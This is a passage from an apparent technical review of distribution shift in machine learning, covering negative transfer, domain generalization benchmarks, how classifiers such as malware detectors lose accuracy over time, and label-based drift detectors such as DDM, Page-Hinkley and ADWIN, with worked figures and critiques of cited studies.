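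Experiments can produce severe negative transfer by corrupting the source. *Residual Feature Integration is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer* (2025) tested several transfer methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. When 80% of the pretraining labels were wrong, most methods barely beat chance on the target task, although training without transfer still worked. The paper's own method, REFINE, roughly matched training without transfer, and it outperformed the other transfer methods when the source had unbalanced or easily confused classes. These results are evidence that transfer methods can do worse than training without transfer when the source is useless. They give little indication of how often this happens in practice, because few developers would knowingly use a source with 80% wrong labels.

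### Do specialised methods beat ordinary training?

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalization, in which a model trains on several source domains and sees no data from the target domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of these methods with ordinary training on the pooled source data. Its testbed, DomainBed, used seven image collections and held out one domain at a time. The study tried 20 random choices of training settings for every method and repeated the whole experiment three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average target accuracy in percent.

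| How the researchers chose the settings | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the source domains | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.4 |
| Leaving out one source domain at a time | 63.8 | 64.7 | 61.2 |
| Labelled data from the target | 68.9 | 69.4 | 68.2 |

No specialised method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best published results of specialised methods on four standard datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that their larger network, varied training images and careful tuning explained these results. They did not rule out that older methods would improve with the same changes, but many of the published gains had come from comparisons with a weak baseline.

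In Colored MNIST, a digit's colour predicts its label, but the relationship changes between domains. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every source domain, which should rule out colour. Whether it beat ordinary training depended on how the settings were chosen. With settings chosen using target labels, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. With settings chosen using held-out source data, the scores were 51.8% and 52.0%. IRM could avoid relying on colour, but the held-out source data did not show which settings would make it do so.

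The DomainBed results do not show whether adapting with unlabelled target data works, because DANN had no target data and could only match the source domains with one another. Shortcuts may also do little harm in DomainBed's datasets, as Salaudeen and colleagues later argued about most such benchmarks.

More recent comparisons are somewhat more favourable to specialised methods. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on data that combine several kinds of signal, such as video with sound. They conclude that specialised methods bring only marginal gains over ordinary training, but their results look better than that. When models were trained on several source domains, three of the eight specialised methods had higher average accuracy than ordinary training in all ten comparisons, though not all three did better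 on the two other measures used for sentiment. The most successful of the three, MOOSA, gained between 1.0 and 8.3 points of accuracy.

Other methods were less dependable. MBCD had the best average on one set of kitchen videos with sound, 5.1 points above ordinary training, but came last at diagnosing faults in motors. Several methods also did worse than ordinary training at judging sentiment. Dong and colleagues call this potential negative transfer, but all the methods they compared used the same source data. To show negative transfer, they would have needed to include a model trained without that data.

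Training on labelled data from the target domain made a far larger difference than the choice of method. In the hardest motor test, ordinary training scored 42%, MOOSA scored 51%, and a model trained on labelled target data scored 99.8%.

### Large pretrained models

Pretraining affects how much a specialised method can help. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) tested a method that gives a classifier information about the domain, such as the phrase "a pencil sketch". On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, this usually beat ordinary training on pooled data, but the gain shrank or disappeared with the largest pretrained models. The choice of method may matter more on targets unlike those a model has seen. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* compared ways of fine-tuning CLIP on 33 datasets. They performed about equally well on the more familiar datasets,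 but the paper's own method did significantly better on the more distant ones. The paper also warns that older methods for removing domain differences can make a model like CLIP forget what it learned in pretraining.

Another option is to combine models into an ensemble. According to *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025), ensembles often bring substantial gains, whereas many specialised methods still do not consistently beat ordinary training in fair comparisons.

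A large language model can also classify cases without retraining, given a few labelled target cases in its prompt. Zeng and colleagues tried this in 2024 with GPT-4o mini and 32 target cases, and their small fine-tuned network did much better. The small network had learned from 20,000 labelled source cases, too many to fit in a prompt. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the result is a poor guide to how a current one would compare. It is still a reason to test a prompted model against a small network fine-tuned on the same target labels.

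### Pretraining on the right kind of data

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether models pretrained on satellite images cope better with changes in satellite images than models pretrained on everyday photographs. It compares 16 frozen encoders: eight pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and a simple baseline with random filters. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each encoder's output for four datasets, then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

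On clean images, the specialised encoders averaged 84.7% accuracy and the general ones 83.9%. Under shift, the specialised encoders were slightly less accurate overall. Clouds badly reduced every encoder's accuracy, with the average falling from 84% to 34% at the middle cloud level and to 15% at the highest. The encoders' ranking on clean images only moderately predicted their ranking under clouds.

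The specialised encoders did differ from the general ones in calibration error, which is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, with cases grouped by confidence. This error was below 0.04 for both groups on clean images. With clouds at the middle level, it rose to 0.40 for the specialised encoders and 0.24 for the general ones, and the specialised group was worse at every level of all three corruptions. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts confidence using clean labelled data, barely changed the 0.40. Confident errors like these are a poor starting point for test-time adaptation that rewards certainty.

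Lehmann and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Corruption changed the specialised encoders' features less than those of the other encoders, perhaps because their pretraining had rewarded stable features. The specialised encoders' features lost just as much of the information needed to identify the image, but because they changed less, the classifier stayed confident. The evidence is correlational, and one specialised encoder, Panopticon, does not fit the explanation, since it had stable features but was the least overconfident of all. The two groups of encoders also differed in size, architecture and training recipe, so the type of pretraining image may not be the cause.

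Artificial clouds are only a stand-in for a real change of region or sensor. But EarthShift, a 2026 benchmark that Lehmann and colleagues cite, tested eight geospatial models on real changes of place, sensor and period, and also found them no more robust than models with general pretraining. Performance fell by roughly 15 to 20% for all kinds of model, and the fine-tuning strategy made little difference.

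## How fast do classifiers lose accuracy as time passes?

Some classifiers lose a few points of accuracy over several years, while within three years others miss most of the cases they were built to detect. Researchers measure the rate by training a classifier on data up to some date, then testing it, unchanged, on data from each later period. They usually use archived data rather than a running system.

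### How a random split hides decay

A random split into training and test data cannot show decay, because both parts cover the same months. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) compared random splits with splits by date on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. It tested two well-known malware detectors: DREBIN, a linear classifier that looks for features such as permissions, and MaMaDroid, a tree ensemble that models which functions call which. With random splits, DREBIN had an F1 score of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

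Malware comes in families of closely related programs, which makes a random split into training and test data especially misleading. The training data will probably include at least one member of every family, so most of the malware in the test data will be closely related to programs the detector was trained on. After deployment, the detector also has to classify malware from families that did not exist when it was trained.

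Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a fair test. Every training app must be older than every test app. Malicious and harmless apps must come from the same dates, since a detector could otherwise tell them apart by which Android functions existed at the time. The test must contain a realistic share of malware. When malware made up 90% of both the training and test data, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even with older training apps, but a program that called every app malicious would have scored 0.95.

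They also proposed a single number for comparing detectors, the area under time (AUT). If f(k) is the score in month k of N, then

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

AUT (area under time) is the average height of the performance curve. Over 24 months it was 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.64 for a neural network using the same features, although the two had performed about equally well on random splits. But AUT ignores the shape of the curve. A detector that scores 0.9 for one year and 0.3 for the next has an AUT of 0.6, and so does one that declines evenly from 0.9 to 0.3 over the two years. DREBIN did better than the neural network for the first few months, so it might suit someone who retrains often.

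Many public datasets do not allow a time-based test. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) reviewed 100 datasets used to compare models on tabular data. They judged that 53 might drift over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to check. On their own eight industrial datasets, testing on data from a later period changed which models looked best and generally shrank XGBoost's lead over simple neural networks.

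### Wild-Time and its 20% figure

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, compared thirteen training methods on five datasets, using one dataset for two tasks. The table gives the results, in percent, for ordinary training. For the last column, they added data from the later period to the training set.

| Task | Same period | Later period | Later period, with later data in training |
|---|---|---|---|
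| Gender of a pupil in a yearbook photograph | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| Land use in a satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
| Field of a research paper, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 |

The abstract reports an average drop of 20%, but the losses in the table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting scores. In the worst later period for each task, the loss averaged 17.7 points, or 22%. The 20% figure is therefore closer to the worst-period loss than to the average loss, at least for ordinary training.

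The losses also cover different lengths of time. The satellite classifier lost 4 points within two years of the end of its training data. The yearbook classifier was trained on photographs taken before 1970, and its loss of 18.5 points is an average over the following four decades. It was more accurate on photographs from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s, so its decline was not steady.

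These figures don't describe a typical classifier, because Yao and colleagues included only datasets with a substantial and gradual drop in accuracy. None of the thirteen methods they tested consistently beat ordinary training. Methods that trained on the periods in order, ending with the most recent, raised accuracy on research papers from 46% to about 50% but lowered it on satellite images from 54% to about 44%.

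### Outdated models and harder data

A classifier may do worse on later cases because it is out of date or because those cases, like those in a new domain, are harder for any classifier. The last column of the table helps to separate the two causes. In four of the six tasks, a model that had also trained on later data came within two points of the same-period score, so the later cases were not much harder and most of the loss came from the model being out of date. For the yearbook photographs, 3.4 points of the 18.5-point drop remained. For readmission, adding later data made the predictions worse. Yao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that harder data do not explain the drop in any of the tasks.

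Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, argue that benchmarks such as Wild-Time still confuse the two causes, and that what looks like a complete failure to adapt is often only a lag. They compare an old model with an "oracle", a model trained on data from the year of the test. If A(t, τ) is the accuracy in year τ of a model trained on year t, the old model keeps a fraction

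g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

of the oracle's accuracy, capped at 1. An old model with 72% accuracy has a g of 0.9 if the oracle manages only 80%.

Their Temporal Adaptation Score compares the two models' average accuracy over several following years. The Stability Horizon is the largest number of years after training at which g still reaches a chosen threshold. The Drift Horizon adds up how far each year's accuracy is from the model's starting accuracy, counting only the part beyond a small tolerance, and gives the year in which the total passes a limit. With a tolerance of 2 points and a limit of 15, changes of 5, 8 and 11 points bring the total to 3, 9 and 18, so the Drift Horizon is three years.

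The main example is the yearbook data around 1970. One model was 99% accurate on photographs from its own period and 77% accurate on later ones, but its Temporal Adaptation Score was about 90%, which implies that up-to-date models would have reached only about 86% on the later photographs. By this measure, 13 of the 22 points lost came from harder data and 9 from the model being out of date.

That probably overstates how much harder the data became, because an oracle trained on a single year has little training data. On the satellite images, the oracles were at most 33% accurate, while Yao and colleagues' model, trained on images from 2002 to 2015, was 58% accurate on its own period. Training on yearbook photographs from all decades gave 94.6% accuracy on those taken after 1970.

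The two horizons are even less useful. For the satellite images, Iovine and colleagues set the stability threshold at 0.6, so a model could count as stable with an accuracy of about 20%. The Drift Horizon compares a model with its own starting accuracy rather than the oracle, so it cannot separate the two causes. It averaged 6.4 years for one method, but in eight of the ten cases the model never passed the limit in the six years observed, and the researchers recorded those cases as 7 years.

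### Android malware

Android malware has some of the longest records. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) contains more than a million apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) contains 858,859 apps from the same years. Both groups trained LightGBM, a tree ensemble, and Haque and colleagues also tested it on an older collection, API Graph. The table gives F1 scores.

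| Collection | Training data | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API Graph | 2012 | 0.86 (2013) | 0.67 (2014) | 0.68 (2015–2018) |
| LAMDA | 2013–2014 | 0.97 (2013–2014) | 0.59 (2016–2017) | 0.47 (2018–2025) |
| McNdroid | 2013 | 0.92 (2014) | 0.40 (2016–2017) | 0.36 (2018–2025) |

Most of the loss came in the first few years. On API Graph, the score then stopped falling. On LAMDA, it dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovered from 2019 to 2022, and dropped again in 2024.

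On LAMDA, the share of malware that the ageing detector missed rose from 2% to 51% and then 64%, while its false alarm rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. Haque and colleagues suggest that false alarms stayed rare because harmless apps changed little. But Kamol and colleagues compared app features over time and found that harmless apps had changed more than malicious ones. Perhaps the detector flags apps that resemble old malware, and fewer new apps of either kind do.

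The scores for the most recent years are hard to interpret. LAMDA contains only 23 malicious apps from 2025 and 44,640 harmless ones. With a false alarm rate of 1.3%, a detector would wrongly flag about 580 apps, so its F1 score would be 0.07 even if it caught all 23 malicious ones. AUC, which does not depend on class frequencies, fell much less than F1. On McNdroid, it fell from 98% in 2014 to 82% in 2016–2017 and was 84% after that.

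Results for the same detector can also differ widely between studies. *Moirae* (2026) and *MARD* (2026) each present a new malware detector and compare it with two older ones, DroidEvolver and CL-Malware, on 2017–2021 apps from the same public archive. For 2021, *Moirae* reports an F1 score of 0.60 for DroidEvolver, while *MARD* reports 0.14. CL-Malware's accuracy that year was 62% in one study and 71% in the other. One study's figure for one year is therefore weak evidence of how fast a detector loses accuracy.

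The new detector in *MARD* uses large language models without training them on malware, and its F1 score stayed above 0.84 in every year. However, the language models are several years newer than the apps, and the models' training data may have included descriptions of the same malware, so this was not a test on future data.

Detectors that face the same threats can also decline at very different rates. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) tests 15 tool variants with fixed settings on malicious packages from NPM, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Packj_static caught more than 97% of the malicious packages in every period. SAP_DT's detection rate fell from 87% in 2021 to 39% in 2023, and Cerebro's fell from 77% in 2022 to 27% in 2024–2025. But these figures do not include false alarms, so a tool that flagged nearly every package would look just as stable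 as Packj_static.

### Images, audio and video made by AI

Detectors of AI-made media face new generators every few months. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark that Chandra and colleagues released in 2025, contains fakes that circulated online in 2024. For video, the AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower than on earlier benchmarks, a drop that would take a nearly perfect detector close to chance. AUC was 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images.

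This comparison does not show how fast accuracy falls over time, because it combines several years of drift with a change of domain. Researchers had built many of the earlier benchmarks themselves, while the new one came largely from social media, where files are often compressed, cropped or edited.

### Slow decay and falling errors

Many classifiers for business and administrative records lose accuracy more slowly. For example, the New York health insurance model in Liu and colleagues' census data lost 6.4 points over seven years.

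Errors can even fall as time passes. Rubachev and colleagues plotted errors over time for some of their datasets. Errors rose for a model that predicts whether customers will buy home insurance, but seemed to fall for one that predicts loan defaults. A regression model that estimates how long restaurants take to cook an order was less accurate at certain times of day.

A falling error rate does not show that a model is still up to date. Suppose a lender's classifier predicts that every borrower will repay. If the share who default drops from 4% to 2%, its error rate halves even though the classifier has not changed. Similarly, Rubachev and colleagues say that later cases in their loan data may have been easier to predict, and that a model trained on recent data would have done better still.

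### Sudden breaks

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic changed many kinds of data within weeks. Wong and colleagues (2021) studied an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at 24 US hospitals. After the first COVID-19 cases, daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Some of those patients were very ill, so the rise alone does not show that the alert had become less accurate. But Finlayson and colleagues (2021) reported that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alert in April 2020 because of spurious alerts.

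Years of slow decay before 2020 would not have predicted this. Benchmarks also measure the risk of such sudden shifts poorly. Yao and colleagues deliberately left them out, and their hospital records end in 2019. A decay rate measured on such data can help plan routine updates, but it can't be used to estimate how likely the next sudden shift is.

A sudden break is at least easier to notice than slow decay, since hospital staff could see alerts multiply within weeks.

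### Do 91% of models degrade?

The widely repeated claim that 91% of machine learning models degrade over time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). The paper tested how the quality of four standard types of model changed with time since their last training, using datasets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather. The patterns it describes include gradual decline, abrupt failure after a stable period, and increasingly erratic errors.

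The 91% is the share of combinations of model type and dataset that showed degradation. These combinations are not independent. If one dataset drifts strongly, all four model types will probably degrade on it, and the same drift will be counted four times.

The figure also does not mean that 91% of deployed systems fail. A model whose accuracy slips from 95% to 94% has degraded but may still be usable. The experiment tested models without retraining, while many organisations update theirs, and its datasets were not a random sample of the tasks people use machine learning for. The result is good evidence that models commonly degrade when nobody updates them, but not good evidence of how much accuracy they lose.

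### What makes a field fast

Malware detectors age quickly, but it is unclear how much of this is due to attackers trying to evade them. In the NPM data, the share of malicious packages that used any evasion technique fell from 38% in 2011–2020 to 22% in 2024–2025, while several detectors got much worse. Harmless Android apps, whose developers are not trying to evade detection, changed more than malicious ones. Kamol and colleagues attribute this to changes in Android itself and in how developers build apps.

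Classifiers also lose accuracy when new kinds of cases appear. Haque and colleagues found only ten malware families that appeared in every year of their data up to 2024. Most of the ten kept similar features throughout, so an old detector may still recognise them, but it was not trained on the families that came later. New kinds of cases also appear in fields without adversaries. *Dyport*, a benchmark for models that predict new links between biomedical concepts, shows a gradual decline in performance from 2016 to 2022 for every model trained on data up to 2015. Yao and colleagues' news data probably understate the effect, because the researchers kept only the 11 topics that appeared in every year. A news classifier in use would also receive articles on topics that did not exist when it was trained.

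A change in how data are recorded can make classifiers lose accuracy quickly even in a field that changes slowly. Yao and colleagues' hospital models lost 18 points of AUC in predicting deaths, although hospital patients presumably change much more slowly than malware. The models' only inputs were codes for diagnoses and treatments, and in October 2015, in the middle of the test period, US hospitals switched from the ICD-9 coding system to ICD-10. Yao and colleagues mention new treatments and a changing patient population as causes of drift in healthcare, but the switch in codes could by itself make familiar illnesses unrecognisable to a model. It would also explain why adding later records to the training data restored the AUC to 91%. Their experiment does not separate these causes. If the switch caused the loss, hospitals could have prepared for much of it, because they knew the date in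 advance.

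## Can drift be detected when the true labels arrive?

When true labels keep arriving, any drift that makes a classifier worse will raise its measured error rate. Error rates also rise by chance, so someone has to decide how large or how lasting a rise must be to count as drift. A drift detector applies such a rule to the stream of labelled cases and raises an alarm when the rule is met. The standard detectors can pick up large, lasting rises within a few hundred labelled cases, but small rises can take thousands. It is also hard to show that the alarms do more good than updating the classifier on a fixed schedule.

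### Test, then train

The usual way to score a classifier on a stream is test-then-train, or prequential (short for "predictive sequential"), evaluation. The classifier predicts the class of a new case, the true label arrives, and the evaluator records a 1 for a mistake or a 0 for a correct answer. The classifier learns from the case only after the result is recorded. The 1s and 0s form the error stream, which is the input to most detectors that use labels.

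How the evaluator averages errors affects how soon a change becomes visible. Suppose a classifier is wrong 10% of the time over 10,000 cases and 30% of the time over the next 500. Its error rate over all cases rises only to 11%, while its error rate over a sliding window of the last 500 cases is 30%. A fading factor instead slightly reduces the weight of every past case each time a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.998, the average would be about 23%. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues concluded in 2013 that a detector needs sliding windows or fading factors to find changes quickly. They preferred fading factors, which are faster and do not require storing old errors.

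### DDM: error against its own record

Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced DDM, the drift detection method, in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004). It treats each prediction as the toss of a coin that comes up "wrong" with some unknown probability. If the error rate over the first i cases is p, its standard deviation is

s = √(p(1 − p) / i)

A learning classifier's error rate should fall or level off while the distribution is stable. DDM therefore records p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when p + s was lowest. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2 × s_min, and declares drift when it reaches p_min + 3 × s_min. It then trains a new model on the cases that arrived since the warning. If the error rate goes back down after a warning, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

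Suppose a classifier's best error rate so far is 10%, measured over 1,000 cases. Then s_min is about 0.0095 and the drift level is 0.1 + 3 × 0.0095, or about 12.8%. If the error rate now jumps to 30%, the warning comes after about 50 more cases and the alarm after about 104. The new model starts with only the 55 or so cases between the warning and the alarm.

DDM reacts more slowly the longer the classifier has performed well, because p averages over the whole history. If the classifier had made 10% errors over 10,000 cases, the same jump would take about 310 cases to trigger the alarm. RDDM, a later variant that Khan and Sadaoui describe, discards old cases from the calculation to avoid this slowdown.

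In the first tests, a decision tree with DDM ended with a lower error rate than the same tree without it on all eight artificial streams. The reductions were often large. On a stream where the labelling rule had reversed, DDM cut the error from 49% to 8%. It helped a perceptron, which can only learn a linear boundary, little and sometimes slightly raised its error. DDM also raised no alarm on census records from a single point in time, where no drift was expected.

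The one test on real drift used electricity prices in New South Wales. The task was to predict, for each half hour, whether the price would be above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. A decision tree trained on the data DDM selected had an error rate of 10.4% on the final day, compared with 18.7% for a tree trained on all the data and 12.5% for one trained on the last year. But a day has only 48 half hours, so the trees made five, nine and six errors. The final week provides somewhat better evidence, with an error rate of 19.9% for DDM's tree and 23.5% and 24.7% for the other two.

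### Page-Hinkley and the price of a quick alarm

CUSUM (cumulative sum) and its close relative, the Page-Hinkley test, go back to work by E. S. Page in 1954. They add up the errors in excess of what is normal. If e is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, p₀ is the normal error rate and δ is a small tolerance, the sum after each case is

S_new = max(0, S_old + e − p₀ − δ)

The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold λ. With p₀ at 10% and δ at 0.01, each mistake adds 0.89 and each correct answer subtracts 0.11, so S tends to drift back to zero as long as nothing changes. (CUSUM in this form uses a fixed p₀, while common versions of Page-Hinkley estimate it from the stream.)

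If the error rate jumps by Δe and stays there, S grows by Δe − δ per case on average. The expected delay is therefore about

λ / (Δe − δ)

as Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, also note. The table shows what different thresholds cost, in numbers of labelled cases, when the normal error rate is 10% and δ is 0.01. The last column comes from a standard approximation.

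| Threshold λ | Delay after a 25-point jump | Delay after a 5-point jump | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 33 | 200 | about 1,500 |
| 25 | 104 | 625 | about 100,000 |
| 50 | 208 | 1,250 | about 20 million |

Doubling λ from 25 to 50 doubles the delay but makes false alarms about 200 times rarer, since the time to a false alarm grows exponentially with λ. For a classifier that handles 1,000 cases a day, a threshold of 8 would mean a false alarm every day or two. The approximation assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they tend to cluster, which makes false alarms more frequent than the table suggests.

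A rise smaller than δ does not accumulate, so a developer who sets δ to 0.01 ignores a loss of accuracy of up to one percentage point. If p₀ comes from a running average, a slow decline can also go undetected, because p₀ rises along with the error rate and the gap between them may stay below δ.

### ADWIN: every way of cutting the window

ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, needs neither a fixed window length nor a normal error rate. It keeps a window of recent errors and considers every way of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the average error in the two parts differs by more than ε for any cut, it declares drift and drops the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing. For a window of n cases,

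ε = √(ln(4n/α) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n_old + 1/n_new

n_old and n_new are the lengths of the two parts, and a smaller α means fewer false alarms. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average.

For the classifier whose error rate jumped from 10% to 30% after 1,000 cases, ADWIN would need about 225 new cases by this formula with α at 0.002, roughly twice as many as DDM. A jump of 5 points after the same history would never trigger an alarm, because ε cannot fall below about 9.6 points while the older part contains only 1,000 cases. If both parts were equally long, detecting the 5-point jump would take about 6,850 cases in each. The number of cases needed grows roughly with 1/Δe² for ADWIN but with 1/Δe for CUSUM, so ADWIN is especially slow to detect small changes. Commonly used versions react sooner because they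 have a tighter bound that accounts for the variance of the errors.

### When the classifier repairs itself first

These delays all assume that the error rate stays high until the alarm. Minato and colleagues studied an adaptive random forest, an ensemble of decision trees that keep learning from each labelled case. Each tree has its own ADWIN detector. When the detector gives a warning, the forest starts training a replacement tree in the background, and it swaps the trees if the detector confirms the drift. A separate monitor, meant to alert people, tracks the whole forest's errors.

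A CUSUM monitor was attached to a forest of ten trees and tested on sudden changes of different sizes, with 100 runs for each size. With the alarm threshold λ at 50, the formula predicts an alarm about 208 cases after a 25-point jump. The monitor detected fewer than 1% of changes of any size, because the forest recovered before the sum came near 50. With λ at 25, the monitor missed every change below 11 points and only 8% of those near 33 points, but it missed 96% of those at 50 points.

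Bigger changes can be harder to detect because the sum depends on how long the burst of errors lasts as well as how high it is. The sum's peak averaged about 5 for a 3-point jump, about 33 for jumps of 19 to 25 points, and 19 for a 50-point jump, which the forest corrected very quickly. A threshold of 50 is above the average peak for every jump size, while a threshold of 25 is above it for some sizes and below it for others. A threshold of 8 is low enough to catch nearly every jump above 15 points, but it causes frequent false alarms on any stream with an ordinary background of errors.

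To find out what removed the errors, Minato and colleagues replayed the streams from the moment of change with parts of the forest switched off. Ordinary learning within the surviving trees accounted for 98.6% of the removed error and the first tree swap for 0.71%. The swaps still made detection less likely. With λ at 50 and a 33-point jump, the monitor detected the change in 49 of 100 runs when no tree could be swapped, in 18 when only the first swap was allowed, and in none with the full forest. Learning had left so little excess error that the small further reduction from swapping kept the sum below the threshold.

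ADWIN largely avoids the problem when used as the external monitor, because it compares averages and doesn't need errors to accumulate. However, in River, a widely used Python library, a standalone ADWIN tests for change only every 32 cases by default, while the detectors inside the forest test after every case. With those settings, it missed more than half of the changes above 35 points, but when both tested after every case, it missed fewer than 5% of those above 30 points. On simulated financial data, ADWIN detected 1,063 of 1,080 changes in the forest's errors. Page-Hinkley detected none, although it found 932 when it monitored a single tree without internal drift detectors.

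In a real stream of insect recordings with one gradual change, Page-Hinkley raised 86 alarms when it monitored the forest and 7 when it monitored the single tree. The forest had been swapping trees because of noise, and each untrained replacement caused a burst of errors that looked like drift. Because noise can trigger swaps, a developer also can't rely on the forest's log of swaps as the alarm. In the simulations, the forest swapped a tree about once every 170 cases even when nothing had changed.

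How much this matters depends on the purpose of the alarm. If the only aim is to keep accuracy high, a missed alarm does little harm when the forest has already recovered. Turning off its adaptation made every large change detectable, but lowered accuracy after the most severe change from 98.5% to about 74.5%. A bank that wants to know when fraudsters have changed tactics has more reason to worry, because its classifier could adapt to a new kind of fraud without anyone noticing. The experiments gave the forest each true label before the next prediction, and it could not have recovered so quickly with late labels.

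### Drift that depends on the window

*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) raises a more basic objection. A detector is supposed to tell whether the distribution differs between two moments, but it has only one case from each. It therefore compares two groups of cases, and the result depends on where the groups begin and end.

In their example, a variable's average rises in small steps from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. If a detector cuts this stretch in the middle, the averages of the two halves differ by about 5, half the true difference between start and end. If it cuts close to the end, the newer part represents the present well, but the older part mixes nearly everything that came before. No single cut represents both ends well. An abrupt change has a correct cut, but finding it requires knowing when the change happened, which is what the detector is meant to determine.

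Their second point is that researchers usually cannot check whether an alarm on real data was right, because the true dates of drift are unknown. Researchers often judge a detector by whether the classifier becomes more accurate when it is reset after each alarm. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this the fallacy of affirming the consequent. An improvement does not show that the alarms were correct, even though correct alarms may improve accuracy, because frequent resets may help merely by making the classifier learn from recent data.

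The second point is stronger than the first. Every statistic depends on its sample, and ADWIN's search over all cuts is a reasonable answer when the change is abrupt. An operator may also care more about whether the classifier now makes more mistakes than about whether P(X,Y) has changed, and more labels can show whether it does. But the objection applies to much of the published evidence for drift detectors, which consists of gains in accuracy on real streams.

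### Detectors against a timetable

The electricity data show how misleading such gains can be. Gower-Winter and colleagues ran many classifiers on this stream and ten others, scoring them by test-then-train. Several used naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the features as independent of one another within each class. These are some of the accuracies on the electricity data.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
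|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, never reset | 76.3 |
| Naive Bayes, reset when ADWIN raises an alarm | 82.3 |
| Naive Bayes, reset when DDM raises an alarm | 82.4 |
| Repeat the last true label | 84.8 |
| Naive Bayes, reset every 60 cases | 86.3 |
| Adaptive random forest | 88.3 |

Adding DDM raised accuracy by 6 points, but resetting the model every 60 cases, without checking for drift, raised it by 10. Predicting that the price would do what it had done half an hour earlier also beat DDM, without using any features. Prices above their daily average tend to stay there for a while, so a model trained on at most the last 30 hours of data benefits from their recent direction.

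Bifet (2017) had already made this point in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress*. He showed that a "non-change detector" could improve a classifier's accuracy, and attributed this to dependence between successive cases. According to Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, rebuilding the classifier after a fixed number of cases gave better accuracy than any of the detectors in Bifet's comparison.

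Komorniczak tested the same measure on artificial streams, where the times of the changes are known, using a detector that raised alarms at random. Higher accuracy was associated with fewer missed changes, but also with more false alarms and with alarms further from the true changes. In streams from two of the seven generators, the changes barely affected accuracy, so accuracy was almost useless as a measure of detection quality.

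On the eleven streams, however, detectors sometimes beat timed resets. The resets beat DDM on nine streams with naive Bayes, but on only four with a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as cases arrive. They did badly on the two insect streams, where the researchers who made the data had engineered the changes. On the stream with abrupt changes, naive Bayes scored 53.6% without resets, 54.2% with timed resets, 61.2% with DDM and 63.2% with ADWIN. On the one with incremental changes, timed resets lowered accuracy from 46.5% to 39.2%, while DDM raised it to 52.5%. DDM never did worse than plain naive Bayes, and it did better on nine of the eleven streams.

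The choice of classifier mattered more than the choice of detector. The adaptive random forest, which uses drift detectors internally, had the best median rank of all the methods. A streaming forest without drift detection ranked close behind, as did two ordinary random forests retrained at intervals, one on recent cases only and the other on all cases so far.

The ordinary forests were at a disadvantage in that comparison because they updated only every 50 cases (or every 500 or 5,000 on some longer streams), while the streaming forests learned from every case. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore reran the streaming forests on the slower schedule. One of the two ordinary forests then had the highest accuracy on all eleven streams. The researchers ask what a drift detector is for if keeping the data and retraining works better.

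The result does not fully support that conclusion, because different ordinary forests won on different streams. The one that used only recent cases was better on the electricity data and both insect streams, by 3 to 7 points. The one that kept all cases was better on the other eight, by as much as 16 points. Somebody running a classifier has to choose between them in advance, and a drift detector is supposed to help with that choice by showing whether old cases still apply. The forest that kept all cases beat the adaptive forest on eight streams and lost on the three where forgetting helped.

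The slower schedule also deprives streaming methods of the quick updates they depend on. This is realistic where labels come in batches, but unfair where they arrive immediately. Gower-Winter and colleagues still see a use for detection, but think its purpose is misplaced. They would like detectors to show where and how the data have changed, because an alarm that signals only that drift has occurred gives little guidance on what to do. Whether to retrain after an alarm is a separate decision.

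### Which detector is best?

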